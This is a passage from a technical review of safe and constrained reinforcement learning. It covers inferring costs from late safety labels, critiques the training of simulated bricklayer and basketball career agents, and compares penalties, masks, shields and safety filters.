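Knowing the total can greatly increase the return. Suppose the first step uses either none of the budget or all of it, with equal probability, and the second offers a large reward that uses the whole budget. An agent that knows its total can take the reward half the time, while one that doesn't must always refuse it. McMahan and Zhu prove that the return lost by not knowing the total can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

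Finding a policy that satisfies anytime constraints can take a lot of computation. The problem includes the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and no known method solves every case of that quickly. The difficulty depends on how many different cost totals can arise. The worker's costs are both multiples of 0.02, so he has at most 26 possible totals in any year. With irregular costs, the number can double at every step, and McMahan and Zhu's exact method took about a minute for 15 steps. Rounding the costs down let them solve 100 steps in two seconds, but the resulting policy may exceed the budget by up to 10%.

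Jiang and colleagues use the running total to decide when to penalize the agent. An episode within the budget keeps its full return, and one that goes over loses λ times its total cost. For the worker, any λ above about 2.45 makes 19 heavy and 30 light years the best plan, because heavy work throughout then scores less than this mix's 37. The ordinary Lagrangian never favors the mix over all other plans. It scores every plan the same at λ = 5, and at any other value it prefers either all heavy or all light work.

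All these methods require the agent to see when damage occurs. In a second version of Castellano and colleagues' problem, going left does damage 60% of the time. An agent that sees this happen can keep going left until the fifth unit of damage, about 8.3 steps on average, but an agent that can't see it has to assume that every step left does damage and stop after five steps.

### When the recorded cost is always zero

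Now hide the worker's damage. Suppose the training data contain a reward for every year but a 0 wherever a cost should be. The estimate of J_C is then 0, and the update becomes

λ ← max(0, λ − α · B)

With α = 0.5, the Lagrange multiplier falls by 1.25 a round, so a starting value of 5 reaches zero after four rounds. The agent then maximises the plain reward and does heavy work for all 49 years. Its true cost is 4.9, but the training records show a cost of 0 and a budget of 2.5, so an engineer who checks them would conclude that the policy is safe.

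Fixing the multiplier at 5 would not help, because 5 times 0 is still 0. CPO would estimate that every policy is within the budget, so it would accept the same updates as it would without a constraint. The budget counter would stay at 2.5, every action's minimal budget would stay at 0, and Jiang and colleagues' penalty would never apply. Each method would therefore only maximise return.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) studies an even simpler learner, which tries several options repeatedly and drops each one at the first sign of damage. If an option does damage 10% of the time, the learner needs ten trials on average to drop it. It can't learn to avoid damage without causing some, and if the damage signal is always 0, it never drops anything. Some other methods try to reconstruct the missing damage signal from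 later feedback, such as the time at which an episode ends.

### Treating an early ending as the cost

Maass and Janzen argue that standard CMDP methods cannot diagnose their agents' early endings, because the agent never observes the constraint "as a running cost". They do not test this claim. One of their training variants applies a fixed penalty when the agent does too little of the dominant activity, but they report no experiment with CPO or with a multiplier that adjusts during training.

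The argument holds for damage, which the agent cannot see, but the agent can see that an episode has ended. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a CMDP that doesn't require anyone to measure damage. The cost is 1 when the agent enters a failure state and 0 at every other step. With γ = 1, the expected total cost is the probability of failure, so a budget of 0.05 allows an average of one failure in twenty episodes.

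On the twenty-period machine, such a cost would correct one fault in the return. Breaking the machine in the last period earns 1 more than the best plan that preserves it, so any penalty above 1 would make preserving it the better plan. The cost would help much less with learning, because it arrives only at the moment of failure and so doesn't solve the credit assignment problem. The return already penalises most failures, and small failure rates are hard to estimate. A policy that fails in 5% of episodes has about a 36% chance of completing a batch of twenty without a failure.

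### A limit that depends on recent work

A budget for damage does not express the bricklayer's work-share rule, which requires at least 15% block laying on average over five years. Nor does a minimum for the whole career. Someone who lays blocks full-time for eight years and then stops has an average of 16% over 49 years. But his five-year average falls to zero in year 13, and the career ends there. The rule sets a new minimum each year:

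share needed this year = 0.75 − (sum of the shares in the previous four years)

Two bricklayers in their fifth year might both plan to spend 10% of their time on block laying. The first has spent 30%, 15%, 15% and 10% on it so far, so his five-year average will be 16% and he keeps his job. The second has spent 10%, 15%, 15% and 10%, so his average will be 12% and he loses it. If their damage is the same, their pain signals are too, and an agent that sees only those signals cannot tell the two situations apart. Maass and Janzen say the missing record of past shares contributed to the early endings.

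To add that record to the state, the agent would have to store all four previous shares, because the oldest year drops out of the average each time, whereas a damage budget needs only a running total. The agent chose those shares itself, so it could record them without a new sensor. It would still have to learn the 15% threshold from careers that the rule had ended.

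## Inferring an unobserved cost from late feedback

A supervisor who cannot measure damage may still know, once a machine has broken, that the episode went wrong. This judgment labels the whole trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode. Constrained MDP methods need a cost at every step, so using them requires dividing the label among the steps.

Costs that are only delayed are easier to handle than a single label for the whole trajectory, which leaves the individual costs unrecorded. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) describes constraints on cumulative cost as a natural way to handle violations that show up late. A cost that arrives ten steps late still counts towards the same budget, provided the episode lasts that long.

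*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) introduced RLSF, which infers a cost of 0 or 1 for each step from an evaluator's feedback on some of the trajectories. It assumes that the engineer already knows the budget. In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) infer a cost without knowing the budget.

### From one label to a credit for each step

In TraCeS, a person or an automatic monitor marks a trajectory up to some step as acceptable so far or as a violation. Low and colleagues assume that later actions cannot undo a violation. If a trajectory is acceptable at step 20 and a violation at step 40, the first violation happened in steps 21 to 40.

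A recurrent network reads the trajectory and keeps a short summary of everything so far. At each step it produces a credit q between 0 and 1. The product of the credits is the estimated probability that the trajectory is still acceptable:

p_t = q_1 · q_2 · … · q_t

Each credit is therefore the ratio of two successive probabilities, p_t / p_{t−1}. If the estimate falls from 0.96 to 0.48 at the third step, that step's credit is 0.5. No credit exceeds 1, so the estimate never rises, which matches the assumption that violations are permanent.

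The training loss is binary cross-entropy. With y = 1 for an acceptable stretch and y = 0 for a violation, it is

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

An estimate of 0.48 gives a loss of 0.73 if the label is "acceptable" and 0.65 if it is "violation". A violation label lowers the credits of all the steps in the stretch, and an acceptable label raises them. Behaviour that is common in both acceptable and violating trajectories ends up with a credit near 1, while behaviour that occurs mainly in violating trajectories keeps a low credit.

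The network also estimates how uncertain each credit is. During training, Low and colleagues request labels for the trajectories whose total is most uncertain relative to its size.

### Turning credits into a budget

PPO-Lagrangian needs costs that add up, whereas credits multiply. Logarithms convert one into the other:

cost at step t = −log q_t, budget = −log d

Here d is the share of trajectories that the engineer wants to be acceptable. Low and colleagues set it to 0.9, which gives a budget of 0.105. A step with a credit of 1 has a cost of 0, and a step with a credit of 0.5 has a cost of 0.69. PPO-Lagrangian then adjusts its multiplier as usual. Since the cost of a step depends on earlier steps, the policy and the network that predicts future cost also receive the summary of the history.

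This budget is stricter than the 90% target. If 95 of 100 trajectories have an estimated probability of 1 and the other five have 0.01, the average probability is 0.95, which meets the target. But each of those five has a cost of 4.6, so the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the budget. Only about 2% of trajectories could have a probability of 0.01 without exceeding the budget. The extra margin helps only if the network's estimates are accurate.

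### The gap to an oracle

Low and colleagues used 12 simulated robot tasks of 100 to 1,000 steps, in which the robot must not move too fast or leave a permitted area. Each unsafe step has a true cost of 1, and a trajectory is acceptable if its total cost is at most 25. TraCeS has no access to these costs or the limit. The oracle in this comparison is PPO-Lagrangian trained on the true costs.

| Task | Oracle return | Oracle cost | TraCeS return | TraCeS cost |
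|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,313 | 14.4 | 2,885 | 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008 | 2.1 | 2,373 | 22.4 |
| Walker2d | 2,682 | 10.3 | 2,211 | 24.1 |
| Hopper | 1,046 | 29.1 | 1,611 | 17.1 |
| CarRun | 578 | 22.0 | 568 | 23.3 |

TraCeS kept its average cost below the limit of 25 on all 12 tasks, while the oracle exceeded it on five. TraCeS's reward was 13% lower than the oracle's on Ant and 21% lower on HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the oracle's cost was also about a tenth of TraCeS's, so excess caution cannot explain the gap in reward.

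A simpler learner that estimated the cost of each step and the limit separately exceeded a cost of 25 on seven tasks. Low and colleagues suggest this happened because adding the same constant to a trajectory's estimated cost and to the estimated limit leaves the prediction unchanged, so the labels do not determine either number. RLSF, which is given the limit, did better than TraCeS on Walker2d, with a return of 2,798 at a cost of 0.3, but it used more than twice as many labelled trajectories.

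The feedback was also denser than one label per trajectory. The monitor labelled progress every 20 steps, or every 5 on the shorter tasks, which gives up to 50 labels in a 1,000-step episode. Low and colleagues also trained the network on existing data before the agent started learning. Without this pretraining, returns were lower, but average costs stayed below 25 on the four tasks they tried.

Hidden damage more often resembles a harder test, in which each of 5,000 episodes received one label, at its end. Average costs were 16.6 on Ant and 6.2 on CarRun, but 26.6 on AntRun and 50.8 on HalfCheetah, twice the limit. Low and colleagues report average costs for these tasks, but not the share of trajectories within the limit, which d is supposed to control.

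### Costs that add up to the label

TraCeS collects new labels as the policy changes. *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (Gelo, Nangue Tasse et al., 2026) instead uses a fixed set of recorded episodes. The feedback comes from a monitor that stops an episode at the first unsafe step. The label C is 1 if the monitor stopped the episode and 0 otherwise.

They borrow a technique called return decomposition, which researchers developed for delayed rewards. In RUDDER, a 2019 example, a network predicts the final return from each partial trajectory, and each step receives the change in that prediction as its reward. Gelo and colleagues predict the label C instead. If Ĉ_t is the prediction after t steps, the inferred cost is

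c_t = Ĉ_t − Ĉ_{t−1}, with Ĉ_0 = 0

The last step T also receives the remaining error, C − Ĉ_T. When the costs are added, the intermediate predictions cancel, so the total is exactly C, however poor the predictions were.

Gelo and colleagues prove that redistribution leaves the optimal policy unchanged. It doesn't change the total cost of any trajectory, so it doesn't change the expected cost of any policy. The same policies therefore stay within the budget, and the Lagrangian has the same value for each policy.

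### Two ways to blame five steps

Suppose a machine fails at 10 units of damage and runs for five steps, which add 1, 6, 1, 1 and 1 units. The overload at step 2 does most of the damage, but the monitor stops the machine at step 5. Two networks might divide the label as follows.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True damage | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
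| Prediction of network A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.90 | |
| Cost from network A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Prediction of network B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |
| Cost from network B | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1 |

Both sets of costs add up to the label, although network B assigns no cost to the overload. The raw label, with a cost of 1 at step 5 and 0 elsewhere, also satisfies this condition. Since all three satisfy it, only the quality of the predictions can identify the harmful step.

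This does not contradict the proof. The costs from step 2 onwards total 0.90 with either network, so an agent that could predict all later costs exactly would attribute the same cost to the overload in both cases. With limited data, network A makes the connection between the overload and later costs easier to learn. Gelo and colleagues claim that network A has this practical advantage and that the optimum stays the same.

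The proof depends on adding costs without discounting, although the paper's definition of the problem includes a discount factor below 1. With γ = 0.9, the trajectory in the table has a discounted cost of 0.66 under the raw label, 0.71 under network B and 0.85 under network A. A policy that always produced this trajectory would meet a budget of 0.7 under the raw label but exceed it under either network.

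Another problem is that the inferred cost depends on the whole trajectory so far, but the policy and cost estimator receive only the current state and action. TraCeS avoids this by passing them its summary of the history.

Gelo and colleagues tested the method on highway driving and on a robot arm that reaches around a hazard, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. They report roughly five times fewer violations. On the highway task, they found no statistically significant loss of return compared with a policy that ignored safety (p = 0.35), but a moderate loss could easily go undetected with only a few training runs. None of the baselines had access to the true cost of each step, so how far the method falls short of an oracle, if at all, is unknown.

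The budgets were set at the 10th to 50th percentiles of the trajectory costs, but those costs can only be 0 or 1, so it is unclear how the percentiles gave several distinct budgets. Damage also does not accumulate in these tasks. An episode becomes unsafe when the car comes too close to another vehicle or the arm enters the hazard, and the state shows both dangers as they approach.

### What perfect predictions would blame

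Better predictions would not necessarily reveal the damage either. For the machine that breaks in its fifth hard period, a perfect TraCeS network would predict that the machine still works after four hard periods and has failed after five. It would give each of the first four a credit of 1 and the fifth a credit near 0, so it would assign the whole cost to the fifth.

Low and colleagues count it as a success that their inferred costs peak near when a trajectory crosses the limit. When damage is cumulative, that peak shows where the limit is but not which earlier steps contributed to the damage. An agent given a summary of the history can still learn from these costs to stop after four hard periods.

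In the method of Gelo and colleagues, even a network that predicted eventual failure perfectly would assign costs that depend on how the operator ran the machine when the data were collected. If the operator always ran it hard, failure would be certain from the start, so the first period would receive the entire cost. If the operator chose between hard and gentle running by coin toss each period, the probability of failure within twenty periods would be 0.998 after a hard first period and 0.990 after a gentle one. The first period would then receive almost the same cost either way, even though only hard running does damage.

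### Labels without amounts

A label also leaves out how far a trajectory's cost exceeded the limit, which matters when the budget applies to an average. Suppose the limit is 20, nine trajectories cost 10 each and one costs 150. The average is 24, which is over budget. A model that estimates the first nine costs correctly but the last as 30 still ranks and classifies all ten trajectories correctly, yet its estimated average is 12, which is under budget.

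*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) addresses this error. Its data are safe-or-unsafe labels and judgements about which of two trajectories is safer. The standard model for such comparisons, Bradley-Terry, tends to underestimate a few very large costs, so the paper trains the model to score unsafe trajectories above a margin δ, not just above zero.

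On a navigation task with a cost limit of 20, the true cost was 27.0 with the standard model and 18.5 with the margin. The return with the margin was 23.4, compared with 23.5 for an oracle. On a pushing task, the return was 3.2, compared with the oracle's 4.8. The margin needs tuning, since Li and colleagues found that δ = 2 made the agent too cautious. Their method also assumes that the human judgements contain no errors. The size of the excess matters much less for a joint that fails as soon as damage reaches the limit.

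### What the bricklayer's careers would supply

All these methods need labels that vary. To learn about damage, they also need some failures caused by damage and trajectories that differ in how much damage they do. The network needs observations or a history from which it can infer the damage.

Maass and Janzen's formulas calculate damage from the bricklayer's past work shares and efforts, age and body-mass index. A recurrent network could therefore in principle track the damage from this history alone, unless bodies also differed in how well they resist wear.

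The work-share rule ended all 2,000 evaluation careers of the PPO-trained agents, so none of the failures were caused by damage. A network trained on careers like these would learn to penalize too little block laying. That could help the agent reach retirement, because the network could track past work shares, which the agent's observations leave out. But it would also encourage block laying, the most damaging activity, and the labels would not show at what level damage becomes harmful. Neither Maass and Janzen nor Low and colleagues tested this combination.

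Return decomposition would have the same problem if applied to the bricklayer's pay. The PPO-trained agents' careers ended before damage reduced their pay, so there is no lost pay to trace back to earlier work. Maass and Janzen mention RUDDER as related work but do not test it.

Longer careers alone would not be enough. If every bricklayer reached 65 and the label recorded only whether he did, every label would be "acceptable". The inferred costs would then fall towards zero, and the Lagrange multiplier would fall with them. A medical examination at 65 could distinguish worn joints from healthy ones, but someone would have to examine at least some of the workers.

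Expert demonstrations could supply late states without requiring the agent to survive that long. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, learn from safe demonstrations that show rewards but not costs. A record of bricklayers who retired with healthy knees would show an agent a workable pace for a whole career, but not how much harder they could have worked before their knees gave out.

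## Why agents end early, and what fixed shares change

Maass and Janzen trained their bricklayers in three ways and tested each trained agent on 100 careers under the real rules. Only the agents with fixed shares, which could not choose how to divide their time, reached 65.

### Three ways of training

In the first set of runs, PPO learned both shares and effort under the real rules. A training career ended as soon as the agent broke the 15% work-share rule. Across 20 runs, the test careers ended at an average age of 27.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0 years.

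An agent whose simulated careers end in the worker's twenties never reaches the years in which damage reduces pay. Maass and Janzen therefore trained Dyna agents without early endings, so every simulated career lasted to 65, and gave them a fixed penalty when they did too little block laying. Under the real rules, these agents' careers ended at 24.7 on average, which was 3.1 years sooner still, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.028). Half the runs ended at 21.

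With fixed shares, the agent followed a preset division of time for each age and learned only how much effort to exert. All ten runs reached age 65. They also reached it when Maass and Janzen kept the early endings in training, so fixed shares were enough without the extra years of experience.

The basketball simulation gave the same pattern.

| Training | Bricklayer's career ends at | Basketball career ends at |
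|---|---|---|
| PPO, learned shares, real rules | 27.8 | 22.6 |
| Dyna, learned shares, endings lifted, flat penalty | 24.7 | 21.2 |
| Dyna, fixed shares | 65 (full career) | 38 (full career) |

The second basketball result comes from 60 runs with penalty weights of 0.5, 1 and 2. The difference from PPO is 1.4 years (p = 0.003).

If the rule waits for a full record, neither career can end before age 21. By then, a bricklayer who starts at 16 has five years of past shares, and a basketball player who starts at 18 has three seasons. The basketball average of 21.2 therefore means that at least three-quarters of those careers ended at the first check. If half the bricklayer runs ended at 21, the other half must have averaged about 28.4, slightly later than PPO. Lifting the endings seems to have split the runs into immediate failures and ordinary ones, which can't be seen from the average.

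Maass and Janzen write that access to the full horizon alone reduces the completion rate. PPO's completion rate was already 0%, so it could not fall. The length of the failed careers changed instead. The runs with access to the full horizon also replaced the ending with a penalty and added Dyna's planning updates, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the three changes.

The result doesn't depend on the exact work-share rule. Maass and Janzen varied the window (3, 5 or 7 years) and the threshold (10%, 15% or 20%), and ran each method five times for each of the nine combinations. PPO completed in none of its 45 runs, and agents with fixed shares completed in all 45 of theirs.

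### Too little of the best-paid work

The work-share rule ended every test career of the PPO-trained agents, at an average damage of about 0.16. An agent that always chose the best-paid work would never break this rule, so these endings don't fit the problem as Maass and Janzen introduce it, in which actions that look attractive now do harm later.

A sensible plan for the whole career wouldn't break the rule either. Suppose an agent working at full effort raises block laying from 10% to 15% of its time and cuts pointing and finishing by the same amount. By Maass and Janzen's formulas, this adds about 2% of full pay each year and, for a worker with a body-mass index of 22, less than 0.001 of damage a year. The agent would keep its job for decades. Greed can't explain why it doesn't make this change, and avoiding so little damage is a poor reason not to.

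In Maass's later study, a career instead ends once wear leaves no mix of work that produces enough output. Simulated floor layers who work at full effort last to age 55.2 on average, and those who spare their knees from the first day last to 61.5, so hard work does shorten careers there. In the bricklayer experiment, agents failed to learn a staffing rule, which is a different problem from wearing out too soon.

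The reported average damage of 0.16 is hard to reconcile with the printed formulas. A worker with a body-mass index of 22 might lay blocks full-time at full effort until age 23, then cut block-laying to just under 15% of his time and spend the rest on scaffold work, the next most hazardous activity. Under the formulas, his damage is only about 0.08 when the rule ends his career at 28. With a body-mass index of 25, it is still below 0.14. Heavier workers, some damage at the start, or a few much longer careers might explain the higher average.

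Maass and Janzen suggest that a signal with more information at low damage could help agents complete their careers. But a clearer damage signal would give the agent reason to do less of the most harmful work, and these agents' careers ended because they did too little of it. A useful warning would have to track the five-year work share.

### Could the penalty have lowered the share?

For the agents trained without early endings, Maass and Janzen blame the penalty, whose equilibrium they say drives the share of the dominant activity to zero. The training objective can be written as

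score = return − w · (number of years below the required share)

where w is the yearly charge. A policy that always meets the requirement pays nothing. If a policy with a low share beats it with the charge included, that policy must have earned more before the charge as well. The charge can fail to prevent a low share, but it cannot make one attractive.

A theorem in *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) also counts against the equilibrium explanation. It shows that, for agents that receive a bonus for varied actions, a large enough fixed penalty makes the optimal policy as safe as the designer wants, short of perfect safety. The theorem assumes that the state shows when a violation occurs, so the bricklayer's state would need to include past shares. It also applies only to the optimal policy, which training may not find.

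Pay over a full career offers a better explanation of why the share might fall. These estimates use Maass and Janzen's formulas for a worker with a body-mass index of 22 who works at full effort and faces no early ending:

| Work plan | Age when damage first cuts pay | Pay over 49 years |
|---|---|---|
| Block laying only | about 39 | about 31 |
| Scaffold work only | about 62 | about 40 |
| 15% block laying, 85% scaffold work | about 57 | about 40 |

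An agent that experiences all 49 years can therefore learn that full-time block laying is a bad plan, but PPO rarely lasts that long under the real rules. Once the agent spends most of its time on scaffold work, the last two plans differ in pay by only about 1%, so pay gives little guidance near the threshold. But with any sizeable yearly charge, the plan with 15% block laying should score highest.

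An agent may still miss it because the penalty is flat. The penalty is the same for a share of 2% as for a share of 14%, so an agent whose shares all stay within this range can't tell from the penalty which way to move. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) proves a bound on the PPO gradient that shrinks as rewards become more alike, and a constant penalty adds nothing to the variation between rewards. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes a similar failure at a sudden drop in reward. Subtracting a baseline helps while the agent still samples both sides of the drop, but it can't lead the agent back once the informative samples are gone.

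At the start of training, the bricklayer probably samples both sides of the 15% threshold. If every division of time among the seven activities is equally likely, block laying gets more than 15% of the time in about 38% of years. Flatness can therefore explain why an agent stays below the threshold, but something else must move it there. One candidate, which Maass and Janzen did not test, is a preference for less damaging work learned from the late years.

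### What else could end the careers

That preference cannot explain the PPO runs, in which careers ended before damage cut pay. The agents' starting point may matter more in these runs. An equal division among seven activities gives block laying 14.3%, just below the 15% threshold. If an untrained agent chose uniformly among all possible divisions each year, nearly 60% of its careers would end at 21. PPO's bonus for varied actions, which Maass and Janzen weight at 0.05, also pushes the agent towards an equal division.

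This explanation works less well for basketball. An equal division among six activities gives post play 16.7%, above the 12% threshold, and uniform random choice would end only about 30% of careers at the first check. Among agents trained without the endings, at least three-quarters of careers ended at that check, so training must have lowered post play's share. Starting below the threshold also can't explain why the PPO-trained bricklayers failed when Maass and Janzen set the threshold at 10%.

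Another possible cause is that the agent has no record of its past shares. It could still satisfy the rule by spending 20% of its time on block laying every year, but that policy is harder to learn when the agent can't see why a career ended. Random variation adds to the difficulty, because a full career contains 45 five-year windows and a low average in any one of them ends the career.

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested remedies for a similar problem in a driving game. A simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins, and could end the ride because of coins collected within a recent window. Their method, TermPG, learned from the endings how much each action contributed to them, and gave the policy the running total as an input. It also discounted future reward by the estimated chance that the ride would continue.

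| Method | Reward, coin game | Reward, endings modelled on human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| With memory | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| With a fixed penalty for an ending | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |

Memory alone did not help, although a policy with memory can in principle keep the total itself. The fixed penalty helped mainly in the second version of the game. Both problems have the same mathematical form: if each year of block laying counts as a negative cost, the work-share rule becomes a very steep version of the passenger's rule. For instance, with the same function ρ, the yearly chance of an ending could be

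ρ(100 · (0.75 − sum of the last five shares))

The chance would be about 99% at an average share of 14% and under 1% at 16%. TermPG might therefore suit the bricklayer, even if the engineer did not know the exact window. In the driving game, assuming a window half or twice the true length had little effect. The steep drop between 14% and 16% would make learning harder, because almost all the information comes from shares close to the threshold.

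The reward baseline in Maass and Janzen's PPO may also cause agents to end early, though they do not list it as a cause. They keep a running average of the yearly reward, r̄. Suppose the code subtracts r̄ from every reward before summing them, and the agent receives 0.6 a year, so r̄ is also 0.6. Without the subtraction, a 12-year career has a return of 7.2 and a 49-year career has a return of 29.4. With it, both have a return of 0, so training does not favor the longer career.

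In *Reward Centering* (2024), Naik, Wan and colleagues warn against this use of an average reward. In their example, an agent in a maze loses 1 at every step until it reaches the exit, so it should leave quickly. Subtracting the average turns every reward into 0 and makes all routes equally good. In the bricklayer's case, pay is never negative, but the subtraction would turn years with below-average pay into negative rewards. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) shows that negative rewards can make ending early the best strategy.

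Whether this happened depends on the code. Subtracting a constant from the whole return, as REINFORCE does with a baseline, leaves the expected update unchanged. The explanation also fails for the runs with lifted endings, because all their training careers had the same length, so the subtraction took the same total from each. A short rerun of PPO without r̄ would test the explanation.

### Penalties with a slope

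Maass and Janzen propose replacing the flat charge with the penalty −λ log(s − α), where s is the share of block laying and α is the threshold. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.15, the penalty is 0.16 at a share of 35% and 0.39 at 17%. It grows without limit as the share approaches 15%, so an agent above the threshold would face a large penalty before crossing it. However, the formula is undefined at or below 15%, and an equal division of time puts the bricklayer in that range. Training would have to start from a higher share or use another penalty below the threshold.

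A charge proportional to the shortfall or to its square works on that side. But *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties generally enforce a limit exactly only if their weight is infinite, while some penalties with a sharp corner can do so with a finite weight. Suppose the agent gained 0.004 for each percentage point of block laying it gave up. With a squared charge of 10 · (0.15 − s)², it would settle at 13% and lose its job. Raising the weight to 1,000 would bring it to 14.98%, which is still too low. With a proportional charge of 0.5 · (0.15 − s), it would stop at 15%.

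Another approach, used in *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), keeps the endings but makes their probability proportional to the violation. If the largest recent shortfall were 15 percentage points and the maximum chance 50%, a shortfall of 3 points would end the training career 10% of the time. The agent would then have a reason to raise its share even while it remained below the threshold, and it would sometimes reach later years.

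Combining such endings with penalties can backfire. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) notes that the method scales down penalties along with rewards as the chance of an ending rises. When that chance is 80%, a penalty of 1 counts as only 0.2, so a larger violation can reduce the penalty for other bad behaviour. The paper therefore uses only non-negative rewards. The bricklayer's pay is already non-negative, provided nobody adds the flat share penalty back in. This effect can't explain the careers that ended at 24.7, because their training had no early endings to scale down the penalty.

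Maass and Janzen also leave open whether soft actor-critic (SAC) would avoid the problem. SAC rewards variety in the agent's actions more systematically than PPO, so it might keep sampling shares above the threshold for longer. For the bricklayer, however, a strong reward for variety also favours an average share that is too low. Maass and Janzen also propose separate networks for shares and effort. Both outputs currently depend on the same first layers, so an update that changes effort can also change the shares.

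### What fixed shares solve

Fixed shares remove the decision that the other agents got wrong. The preset division gives block laying enough time, so even an untrained agent would pass, whatever effort it chose. The 10 bricklayer runs, the 10 basketball runs and the 45 runs in the threshold sweep therefore provide little evidence about learning. They do show that no other ending condition, such as the capacity check, stopped these agents.

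The preset shares also contain part of the answer, because Maass and Janzen took them, age by age, from the dynamic-programming solution, which an engineer with a real machine would not have. It is also unclear how they optimised the shares, because their account is circular. They write that the backward pass searched over effort using the optimal shares, and that those shares came from the same pass.

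Satisfying the rule takes much less information. An engineer who knows the 15% threshold could require at least that share every year and let the agent decide the rest. If p_1, …, p_7 are the agent's own proportions, which add up to 1, and p_1 is for block laying, the shares become

block laying = 0.15 + 0.85 · p_1, every other activity = 0.85 · p_i

No choice of proportions can now break the rule. An equal division gives block laying 27%, so the agent starts well above the threshold. *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this kind of construction to two overlapping minimum shares and proves that it excludes no good policies that meet those minimums. For the bricklayer, a yearly minimum is slightly stricter than the real rule, which would allow a year without block laying if the other four years averaged 18.75%.

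More complicated limits need a more general method. *Autoregressive Policy Optimization for Constrained Allocation Tasks* (Winkel, Strauß and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that chooses the shares one at a time. For each activity, it calculates the lowest and highest share that still leave a valid way to divide the remaining time, then draws a share from that range. The method can produce any division that satisfies the limits and none that violates them.

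The order in which the method chooses shares can distort early training. With seven activities and no limits, drawing each share uniformly from what remains would give the first activity 50% on average and the last under 2%. Winkel and colleagues found that such a bias can prevent proper exploration and make the policy settle too early. They correct it by sampling evenly from the valid divisions and fitting the starting distributions to those samples. Their finding makes it more plausible that the starting shares matter for the bricklayer too.

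Maass and Janzen plan to test a weaker control with shares that are fixed but not optimal. This would show how much the agents gain from the solution's choice of shares. A yearly minimum would also test whether an agent can learn to divide its time well once it can no longer lose its job by dividing it badly. Neither version would ensure that agents choose effort well, and agents with fixed shares still learned to start their careers at maximum effort.

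### The CMA-ES check

Fixing the shares could also have excluded better careers. To check this, Maass and Janzen used CMA-ES, a search method that needs no gradients. *The Modular CMA-ES* (2026) describes the method as drawing candidate solutions from a normal distribution and moving the distribution towards the best of them. It also adjusts the distribution's size and shape to favour directions that have worked.

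Each candidate was a full career plan that set a block-laying share and an effort for each of the 49 years, 98 numbers in all. The share could range from 15% to 80% and the effort from 0.05 to 1. The search evaluated 15,000 plans, 50 in each of 300 rounds. The best one matched the dynamic-programming reference to three significant figures in reward, final damage and final M. Maass and Janzen conclude that fixed shares lose nothing within the range they searched.

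That range leaves out most of the agent's possible choices. A complete plan would set a share of time and an effort level for each of the seven activities every year, 686 numbers in all. The search divided the remaining time equally among the other six activities and fixed their effort at 0.4, so it could not replace a poor activity with a better one.

The activity scores show that such a replacement would help. The six other activities average 58.2 for performance and 30 for hazard, while pointing and finishing scores 62 and 25. If the bricklayer kept his block laying the same and spent the rest of his time on pointing and finishing at the same effort, he would earn more every year and do less damage. This holds for every plan in the search, including the best one. Since that plan's reward matches the reference's to three figures, a career with a higher return than the reference almost certainly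 exists.

Maass and Janzen acknowledge that they have not solved the full problem, which has more activities to choose from. They expect that solving it could only widen the gap in final M between their trained agents and the reference, whose final M is 0.794. It might instead narrow the gap, because dynamic programming maximises return, not final M. The extra activities cannot lower the best return, but the plan that earns it might preserve less tissue.

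## Shields and filters, and what they must know

Fixed shares are an example of an action restriction, a rule that limits which actions the agent can take in each situation. Fixed shares depend only on the worker's age, but most other restrictions depend on the state, so they require some measure of how close the agent is to failure.

### Masks, shields, projection and learned filters

Suppose a policy runs a machine hard with probability 0.5, runs it gently with probability 0.3 and leaves it idle with probability 0.2. A mask removes hard running before the agent chooses and rescales the rest, so gentle running gets 0.6 and idling 0.4. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, define a shield in this way:

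π_S(a | s) = π(a | s) · S(s, a) / Z

S(s, a) is 1 for a safe action and 0 for an unsafe one, and Z is the total probability of the safe actions. If no action is safe, a default policy takes over.

In other designs, the agent proposes an action, and the shield replaces unsafe proposals with a fallback action. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a safety filter. It reserves "shield" for restrictions computed on a simplified model with finitely many states, but other researchers also use the word for continuous states.

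Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If a worker proposes an effort of 0.9 and the highest safe effort is 0.6, projection gives 0.6, while a fallback might give 0.2.

| Restriction | When it acts | What it does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | before the agent chooses | removes unsafe actions | the unsafe actions in each state |
| Shield or filter with a fallback | after the agent proposes | substitutes a fallback action | the safe states and a fallback that stays within them |
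| Projection | after the agent proposes | substitutes the nearest safe action | the safe actions and a measure of distance between actions |
| Learned filter | usually after the agent proposes | any of the above, using an estimate of what is safe | a simulator or data from which to learn the estimate |

Oh and colleagues describe three common ways to build a filter. One simulates the consequences of an action before allowing it. Another, based on a control barrier function, slows the agent as it approaches the edge of a known safe set. The third works backwards from failure to compute the largest possible safe set.

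### One decision on the machine

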